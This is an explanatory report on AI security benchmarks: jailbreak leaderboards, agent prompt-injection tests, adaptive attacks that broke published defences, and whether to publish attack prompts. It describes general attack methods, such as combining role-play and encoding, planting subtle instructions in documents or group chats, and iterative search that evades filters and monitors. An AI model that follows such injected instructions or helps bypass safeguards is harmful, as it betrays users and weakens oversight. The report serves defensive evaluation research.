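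Comparing models under the same attacks is safer, although the judge may still treat long or oddly formatted answers differently. MLCommons grades each model by dividing the share of its responses flagged as unsafe by a reference model's share. Maple and colleagues expect this to absorb part of the judge's error, but division doesn't cancel false alarms as subtraction does. If two models have true unsafe rates of 2% and 10%, a judge that misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones would flag 11.5% of the first model's responses and 17.4% of the second's. The ranking would be correct, but the second model would appear only 1.5 times worse when it is actually five times worse. With the first as the reference, the second would receive a grade of "Fair" instead of "Poor".

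### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests closed models through their makers' public interfaces and counts working attacks instead of unsafe responses. Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 publicly known or adapted techniques, such as role-play and encoding. A program randomly combined these techniques into 1,000 attack variants, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

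The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on many different requests. A jailbreak variant counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each variant on 8 requests per domain and then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it succeeded on fewer than half.

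| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The models resisted jailbreaks better in biology than in the other domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Ten of the expert's variants worked for biology on the older Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

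The cost estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tries variants in random order. It multiplies the price of a query by the expected number of variants tried and the number of queries needed to test each one. It also allows for duplication, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks. The dollar figures depend on these assumptions, so they are best used to compare models. The order of the models did not change when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions.

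FAR.AI's judge makes the opposite kind of error to MLCommons' judge. On 600 responses labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These figures slightly understate its error rates, because FAR.AI had people recheck only the responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed, which can only lower the measured rates.

With so few false alarms, a variant is very unlikely to reach 54 successes out of 72 by mistake. Misses are a greater concern because, at the measured error rates, a variant that really succeeded on 80% of requests would score about 62% and would not count as universal. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown because FAR.AI labelled 200 responses from earlier models by the same two companies and, after review, found no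 real jailbreaks among them.

### What finding none in 1,000 means

If a share r of all possible variants were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. This upper limit on r is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws, which statisticians call the rule of three. FAR.AI's result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 variants of this kind would pass its test on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

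The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a success rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 successful combinations. The rule does not apply to the 500 expert variants because they were not a random sample, but their failure is good evidence that the two models resist what a skilled tester would try first.

FAR.AI converts the same limit into money. It states with 95% confidence that if a universal jailbreak exists for these models, an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This is an overstatement, because the limit applies to the average cost of a random search, and a lucky attacker could pay less. The limit is also weak evidence about attackers who use other methods. FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.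 The $14,200 figure can't be used to rank the two models either, because it is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for biology on Grok and Gemini.

The judge also checks whether a response is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct. A universal jailbreak on the leaderboard therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but the answers it produced may not work.

### The Minimal Standard

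Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. In it, FAR.AI asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably yield practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covers only attacks fixed in advance.

Timm and colleagues claim that a model which fails the standard falls short of the state of the art, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would have stopped these attacks. They do not claim that a model which meets the standard is secure. The defences include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that check its reasoning or internal signals. Anthropic has used such filters since May 2025, and OpenAI has used layered defences since July 2025.

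In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues could not identify any established practice for protecting against adversarial examples. The Minimal Standard is an attempt to define one for jailbreaks, and its advantage is that it is based on what competitors already do. It is still one organisation's proposal, and that organisation chose the techniques and the threshold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had so many universal jailbreaks that their failure is hard to attribute to either choice, but a model with only one or two would be harder to judge.

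### Agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, edit files or send money. Prompt injection is more dangerous for agents because the hidden instructions can lead to real actions. AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is still the most popular benchmark of such attacks, according to *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack.

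AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. As *AutoPI* (2026) explains, a program then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was met. For instance, if the goal was to send a payment, the program can look for that payment. This avoids most of the problems with automated judges, but it only works for goals that a program can check. The number of pairs depends on the version. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) gives 629, while *AutoPI* used a later version with 949.

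A good result on such a test may only show that a model resists the particular goals in that test. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *On Task, Off Track* with seven language models, using tasks from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

Gong and colleagues suspected that models might be rejecting the usual attacks because the attacks' goals have so little to do with the user's task. In their example, a user asks for an announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A typical test attack tries to make the model print "HACKED" instead. A subtler one tries to make it write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. Gong and colleagues generated attacks of the second kind from correct answers to each task. With three attempts at each task, these attacks succeeded against every model more often than attacks with fixed goals did. The team also used language tasks,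 such as answering questions about a document, where attacks that aimed at an incorrect answer had success rates 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher than attacks with fixed goals, depending on the model.

Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, still had this weakness. On the language tasks, attacks with fixed goals succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer and 18.4% for those aimed at a harmful one. A wrong starting time matters less than a stolen password, so the danger rose less than the success rate did. But a low success rate on the older test doesn't show that a model ignores hidden instructions in general.

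The choice of benchmark can change a model's score as much as the choice of attack. Against GPT-5.4, 12.6% of the attacks in *INFUSE* (2026) succeeded, compared with 58.1% of those in a part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) that includes tampering with legal filings. Only 9.5% of the attacks in that part succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models as agents in a setting close to real use, and overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. Instructions planted in a group chat succeeded against every model, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads group chats.

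Here too, the measured attack success rate depends on the judge. *INFUSE* scored the same runs with a language model, which gave an average attack success rate of 19.6%, and with a simple program, which gave 15.4%. It also measured how many tasks agents completed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low attack success rate of 8.4%, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have been fairly successful.

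These figures also depend on whether the attacker can revise a failed attempt. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on at most 4.00% of tasks, while revised ones succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues think part of the difficulty is that security benchmarks are too small and change too slowly. By contrast, Terminal-Bench, an ordinary benchmark that measures how well agents do their work, had two new versions in the summer of 2026 alone. *MetaPI* therefore converts ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests. It runs an agent on a normal task, finds text that an outsider could have written, and generates an attack to put there.

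The conversion needs a rule for what counts as an attack, because some outsiders have a legitimate influence on the task. A recruiting agent should consider the qualifications that a job applicant describes in her CV, but she has no authority to instruct the agent to hire her. *MetaPI* counts only the instruction as prompt injection. Without such a rule, a benchmark could penalise an agent for using information that its task required.

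Wang and colleagues applied the method to three benchmarks, covering personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. They tested four defences with models from several companies. None of the defences consistently kept the agent both useful and secure.

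## Why do defences that pass a benchmark fail against new attacks?

A designer has to settle how a defence works before publishing it, and an attacker can study the published design before choosing an attack. The attacker also needs only one way past the defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out. A benchmark of static attacks doesn't let the attacker choose an attack to suit the defence, so a defence can pass by stopping the listed attacks even if the weakness they exploited is still there.

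### Hiding a weakness or removing it

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow gradients step by step to find a damaging change to the image. A defence can stop them by leaving no damaging change to find, or by disrupting the gradients so that the search gets stuck. In the second case, the damaging changes still exist, and an attack that searches differently can find them.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that an attack can't usefully follow. A defence can produce them by including a step that has no usable gradient, by behaving randomly, or by chaining so many calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

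They also listed signs an evaluator can check for. A black-box attacker should not beat a white-box attacker, which is the rule behind the warning in RobustBench's software. Random guessing should not find failures that a gradient search misses. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they can swap in a different picture. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack has probably got stuck, and the defence's score means little.

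Adversarial training comes closer to removing the weakness. Throughout training, a program searches for the allowed change that most damages the current model, and the model then learns from the altered image. Training looks for the parameters θ that solve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here L is the model's error on the altered image, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for robust accuracy. The maximum is the largest error an attacker can cause in the current model using a change in Δ. The program recomputes it as the model changes, so the model never trains against a fixed list of attacks. But the model learns little about changes outside Δ, and Athalye and colleagues cited evidence that the protection carries over poorly to other kinds of change.

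"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in the original papers. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, under about the same limit that RobustBench's main leaderboard uses now.

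### When authors test their own defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. They broke all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

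Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers commonly tested a new defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without asking how the new defence differed. Other attacks optimised a score that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

One of the thirteen defences was k-Winners-Take-All, which RobustBench now lists at 7.40% robust accuracy. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to an image can abruptly change the prediction. This disrupted gradients, as its designers intended, but attacks could still find small changes that caused wrong predictions.

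Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and published the result for every one. Their results are therefore not cherry-picked, but they don't show what share of all defences would fail.

### The Attacker Moves Second

These results concerned image classifiers. When research moved to language models, adaptive testing mostly stopped. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged that language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Researchers who proposed defences either replayed old malicious prompts or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

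In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new rates were above 90% for most of them. The defences were of four kinds:

- Three add instructions to the model's prompt. One of these, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
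- Three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases. Meta-SecAlign, which had a success rate of 2% under static attacks, reached 96%.
- Four are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks.
- Two rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action anyway, the instruction probably came from the untrusted text.

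MELON's results help to show how much an adaptive attacker gains from retrying and how much from knowing the defence's design. With the model Llama-3.3-70B, a static attack succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search that could revise its attempts, but had no information about MELON, succeeded 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the design raised this to 95%. Most of the increase therefore came from retrying, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

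Nasr and colleagues ran the same search against seven defences on AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
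| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no defence. Any defence added to it, even one that did nothing, would also have had an attack success rate of 0%, which its designer could have reported as a perfect result.

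In the table, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences based on prompts give no improvement over an undefended model. They expected a larger search to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini but did not run one. PIGuard also helped on both models, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

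### What the human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to read and could watch how it reacted, and they defeated every challenge.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. Much of this advantage came from having many people try. Only three people tried all 29, of whom the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues thought several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

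Single attempts by contestants usually failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Without MELON (p = 0.111), an attacker needs 17 attempts for about an 86% chance of success. With MELON (p = 0.004), the same chance takes about 500 attempts, nearly thirty times as many, so the attack is slowed but not prevented. That could help where an operator can spot and block someone who keeps trying, but it does little against an attacker who can plant text in thousands of places. The benefit also varied by model, and in the same scenario with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

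### Re-tests in 2026

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven defences against prompt injection in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Nasr and colleagues had also attacked all seven. For each defence, He, Wang and colleagues compared the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any adaptive attack. On the small model Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

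The two averages are not strictly comparable. The static attacks used 420 test cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran those on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". If those cases were easier to attack than the rest, the selection explains part of the gap. With 40 cases, chance alone can also move the rate for a single defence by about 15 points in either direction. The study is therefore better evidence that static scores are too optimistic than it is of the size of the error.

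He et al. give two reasons for the failures. Existing defences check whether text resembles a known attack, so an attacker can evade them by rewording it. They also don't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

A defence can also fail because its training set, even a large one, covers few kinds of attack. He et al. trained a model on attacks from an automated attacker that had settled on two successful templates and kept producing variations of them. The training reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

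In May 2026, Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* re-examined JBShield, a jailbreak defence. JBShield's detector checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its inventors had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even against an attack they had modified with JBShield in mind. Derya and Sunar's adaptive attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against the detector, and up to 30.7% of the time against the full system, which also tries to correct the model's response. Recalibrating the detector did not help, because the flaw was the requirement for both signals.

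Nicholas Carlini was an author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. The two 2026 studies matter partly because they share no authors with those three. However, each 2026 team was proposing a replacement defence, which gave it a reason to show the old ones failing.

### The case for static tests

Static tests are easy to run, and failing one is enough to show that a system is insecure. If an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro obeys 30% of a list of old prompt injections, no expert is needed to show that it is insecure. FAR.AI's leaderboard uses only static attacks, but it still distinguished two models with many universal jailbreaks from two with none. Many real attackers will also copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against these attackers, and a static test is a reasonable measure of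 that value.

Passing a benchmark is much weaker evidence than failing one, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. Static scores can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between defences. On Gemini, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time against Model Armor and never against MELON, but the adaptive search defeated the two defences almost equally often.

### Five remedies and what they cost

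Conferences and journals could require authors to test their defences adaptively, but this takes expert time, and a reviewer can't easily tell a determined attack from a half-hearted one. Authors also have an incentive to stop once their defence appears to hold. Passing such a test establishes little by itself, as the failures of thirteen defences in 2020 and JBShield in 2026 show. The same caution applies to the replacements that the 2026 studies propose, because the figures for them so far are the authors' own. He and colleagues report average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. Derya and Sunar report at most 7%, with the attacker needing 13 times as much computation.

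Independent re-testing removes the conflict of interest, but it depends on code that other people can run. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) spent a few hours on each of 211 image-defence papers with public code and got the code working for only 46. Missing instructions and outdated software caused most of the failures. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defence, so they tend to wait until they can break eight or ten in one paper, and a defence can go years without a serious challenge. Even if a re-test doesn't break a defence, a different attack still might.

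Prize competitions bring in more people with more varied ideas. The 2025 contest paid about $500 in prizes per challenge. Its organisers also had to give their time, pay to run the models, and bring in human judges when contestants disputed the automatic scoring. Contestants differ in skill and choose where to spend their effort, so a defence may survive only because they put less effort into attacking it. A defence that survives contestants competing for a few hundred dollars may also fail against an attacker who stands to gain millions.

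Automated attackers could make adaptive testing routine. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that found successful attacks, which shows that Tramèr and colleagues went too far in 2020 when they insisted that nobody could automate adaptive testing. People checked the search's successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to raise their score without achieving the goal.

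*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can read the code of an image defence and write an attack that at least halves the defended model's accuracy. In March 2025 the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defeated 11 of 51 real defences (21%) and 13 of 24 defences that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises (54%). An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 75% of the exercises but only 13% or 17% of the real defences, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. Model fees were between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

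Those success rates date from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. By 2026, Fang and colleagues' agents could reproduce published jailbreaks fairly accurately, although reproducing a known attack is easier than devising one. The 2025 failures still show that a defence may survive an automated attacker because it is robust or just because its code is old and badly documented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could work with, and no model defeated any of the 16 written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow.

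A provable guarantee is the only remedy that covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided they make only changes to the input that the threat model allows. For image classifiers, it also greatly reduces accuracy. The certified network on RobustBench misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

For agents, some designs limit what an attack can do instead of trying to recognise it. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, makes the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't redirect it. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this type because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. A study by He and colleagues also left them out, because a fair comparison would have needed different tasks. The long record of broken defences therefore provides little evidence about the designs with the strongest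 case for removing the weakness. However, these designs are poorly suited to the many useful tasks in which an agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read. An agent with a fixed plan could also still copy a false starting time from a document into an announcement.

### Are the problems becoming harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even these remedies are becoming harder to apply. An attack on an image classifier has a clear aim and a numerical limit, and anyone can check whether it worked. With a language model, "harmful" has no formal definition and an attacker can type anything. Without a defined goal and a bounded set of attacks, there is nothing precise to prove. It isn't even obvious what should count as an attack, since asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

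Defences have become harder to evaluate. A defence that filters outputs much like the automated judge does can score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same harmful outputs as the filter. Companies also update their models without announcement, so a team repeating an earlier test may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard, and that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that the second may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attack has barely improved.

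FAR.AI's results fit that distinction. Two companies' models withstood every static variant. This is real progress against attackers who use known techniques, but weak evidence that the models would withstand attackers who adapt. The paper's full title claims that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", which is a stronger claim than the paper's argument supports.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a paper aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, and that scientific work focus on narrow, exactly defined problems. Prompt injection is the more promising of the two main attacks on language models for such work. The attacker can still write anything, but a program can often check whether the attack succeeded, for example whether the agent sent an email the attacker wanted.

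## How much of a benchmark should be made public?

A benchmark's organisers can publish their methods and their judge's error rates with little risk. People disagree about whether to publish the attack prompts, the code that produces them, the judge itself, and results detailed enough to show which model is weakest in each area. Publishing these lets outsiders check the benchmark, but it also helps people who want to misuse a model and developers who want to inflate their model's score.

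The 2018 proposal for transparent benchmarks came from a field where how much to publish hardly mattered. RobustBench can publish nearly everything because an altered photograph of, for example, a deer is of no use to a criminal. AutoAttack computes new changes for each model, so developers have no fixed list of altered images to train against, and there is no judge to fool. A jailbreak, by contrast, is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Developers can also train a model to refuse that exact wording, or tune it to exploit the errors of the judge that scores its answers.

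A "transparent" benchmark could therefore mean one with public methods, attack prompts, code, judge, error rates or results for each model, or merely one that auditors may inspect. Three jailbreak benchmarks have drawn the line in different places:

| Benchmark | Public | Withheld | Who may see the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, threat models, attack prompts, judge, evaluation settings | None of these | No permission needed |
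| MLCommons v1.0 | Methods, scoring rules, judge's error rates; each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap; results by hazard and attack type for all models together | Names of the attacks, attack prompts and code; judge's component models, prompts and thresholds; each model's results by hazard or attack type | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
| FAR.AI | Methods, general descriptions of techniques, judge's underlying model and error rates; each model's results in each domain | Working details of successful jailbreaks; full transcripts | Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers, on request |

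MLCommons and FAR.AI both withhold the attack prompts that JailbreakBench requires submitters to publish, but they differ on which results to publish. FAR.AI reveals which of four flagship models has the weakest safeguards on explosives, whereas MLCommons doesn't reveal this for its eight models. The kinds of model tested give some reason for the difference, because a company can add a filter to a model that it hosts, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

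### The case for openness

A written description of a method doesn't fully determine its results. When Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt five published jailbreaks, the success rates with and without the original code differed by about 20 percentage points. If a benchmark's organisers publish only a description, outsiders have to take much of the score on trust.

Openness also exposes weak claims. The researchers who broke a series of published image defences mostly worked from public code. More recently, MLCommons published the error rates of its benchmark's judge, so anyone can work out that they are inconsistent with the benchmark's results. But finding the cause would take the labelled responses, which MLCommons shows only to approved reviewers.

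Developers also need the prompts to reproduce a failure and test a repair. Publication does lead to repairs. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have blocked the widely circulated versions. But those repairs can be shallow, since the adapted versions still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital that customises an open-weight model also needs the prompts to test its safeguards, but it is not on FAR.AI's list of eligible recipients.

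Finally, a patient attacker could find much of the secret material elsewhere, because MLCommons takes its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing them.

### The case for withholding

A patient attacker would still have to find out which attacks work, which the organisers already know. MLCommons tried various configurations of each attack and kept the most successful. FAR.AI knows which of its 1,500 variants are universal jailbreaks. Publishing that list would eliminate the $58 cost of finding one for Grok 4.5 and would help people who could never have built FAR.AI's tools. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers co-written by the head of FAR.AI, cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

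Publishing a benchmark's prompts also makes its scores less reliable, because developers can train on the prompts, either deliberately or accidentally by collecting web pages that contain them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, warned that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The models may also have improved, and once the test is public, readers can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

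If a benchmark's judge is public, developers can easily build the kind of filter Rando and colleagues warned about, one that misses whatever the judge misses. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, point out that a developer could use the judge from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, as a filter and get a perfect score. Suppose the underlying model gives 100 unsafe responses and the judge misses 16 of them, roughly the miss rate of the jailbreak benchmark's judge. The filter would block the other 84, which is an improvement, but the benchmark would report no unsafe responses even though 16 had reached users.

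### How long a benchmark lasts

McGregor and colleagues built BenchRisk, a scheme for rating how far people can rely on a benchmark when making decisions. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 countermeasures, and scores each benchmark on five qualities. One is longevity, meaning how well the benchmark keeps its value over time.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, estimated by experts, and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the amount by which its countermeasures reduce that risk. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing, which BenchRisk credits with cutting the likelihood by 70%:

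points = (0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.56

Each further countermeasure acts on the remaining risk, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. BenchRisk then converts the total for each quality to a scale from 0 to 100.

McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks for language models on five qualities, including longevity. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. None of the others scored above 28. Twenty scored 11 or less, including six that scored zero. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9, although its scores for the other four qualities were 0 to 7 points lower than the private version's.

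The scores match secrecy so closely because the scheme awards longevity points for it, so they aren't independent evidence that secret benchmarks last longer. To test that, the team compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, but the team considered seven benchmarks far too few for a conclusion. JailbreakBench was not among the 26 benchmarks scored for longevity.

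The ratings also depend on judgement and trust. When five reviewers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. BenchRisk's maintainers take a benchmark author's word that a countermeasure is in place. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, the top scorer. Several, including McGregor, also co-wrote the MLCommons jailbreak paper, which cites BenchRisk in support of withholding material. The scores add little independent support to the argument that developers can train on public prompts, though that argument is sound without them.

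### How MLCommons decided what to withhold

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a result once it is out. They judged each release by the worst harm that might realistically follow instead of the harm they expected. For each hazard, they considered:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be
- whether anyone could undo it
- whether the content has a lawful use
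- whether attackers mainly lack information or materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

MLCommons expects never to publish results on indiscriminate weapons in more detail than a single figure for all models combined, because the worst outcome is catastrophic and specialised knowledge is one of the main things attackers lack. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny because it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. However, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

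A member organisation proposed publishing a model's result for a particular hazard only with a margin of error, because such results are so sensitive, and MLCommons agreed. Version 1.0 can't meet that condition, partly because it has only 24 seed prompts per hazard. If a model's true unsafe rate without attack were 10%, chance alone could move its measured rate by about 12 percentage points in either direction. That margin would not include the judge's mistakes, and the judge's verdicts come with no measure of confidence. MLCommons therefore withheld these results for all eleven hazards. FAR.AI gives margins for its total counts, but they also account only for chance.

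The condition is sensible, but MLCommons didn't apply it to the overall grade and Resilience Gap it published for each named model, which depend on the same judge. Using all 264 seeds would reduce the margin due to chance in the example to under 4 points, but it wouldn't reduce the judge's errors. Withholding the detail also means that a charity choosing a model for a counselling service can't find out how any of the eight responds to questions about suicide.

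Still, MLCommons has become more open since version 0.5. It anonymised that version's results, so readers could not connect a score to a model.

### Middle courses, and whom readers must trust

One compromise is to publish some prompts for practice and keep others hidden for the official test. AILuminate does this with more than 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that practice prompts help developers improve their systems, while hidden ones make it harder to train for the test.

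The jailbreak benchmark has only part of this protection, because its 264 seeds come from the public practice set. Training on that set would probably make a developer's model safer when nobody was attacking it. If the training helped less against jailbreaks, the model's Resilience Gap would grow, and the model would look less resilient. MLCommons plans to take the seeds from the hidden set in later versions.

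Testing a hosted model reveals the hidden prompts to the company that runs it, which may have the most to gain from training on them. MLCommons chose open-weight models partly to control who kept the prompts.

Readers must also trust the organiser to treat companies equally. Employees of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft helped write the MLCommons paper, and two of the eight models came from Google. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that for AILuminate v1.0, sponsors could opt to be included in the public results. Outsiders can't easily rule out favouritism, though none of this shows it. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* make checking harder by prohibiting anyone from publishing unofficial results, even from part of a test.

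A second compromise is to keep replacing the prompts. MLCommons (2026) described a system that retires old prompts and commissions replacements. Readers then have to trust that the new test is as hard as the old one. The organiser can check this by running both on the same models. MLCommons also wants volunteers and members of the public to write prompts. That should bring in more varied ideas, but more people will have seen parts of the test.

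Delaying publication gives developers time to fix weaknesses. FAR.AI sent frontier companies an unredacted report before it published the public one. Delay suits hosted models, provided the companies fix the weakness itself and don't just block the prompts they have seen. It helps less with open-weight models, because people can keep using the old copies.

The last option is to let trusted auditors see everything. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should rely on stored evidence and independent review, not on developers' assurances. But they mention only one outside check of the attack code, and an MLCommons member organisation carried it out. FAR.AI offers access to a wider group, but it decides who counts as an established researcher.

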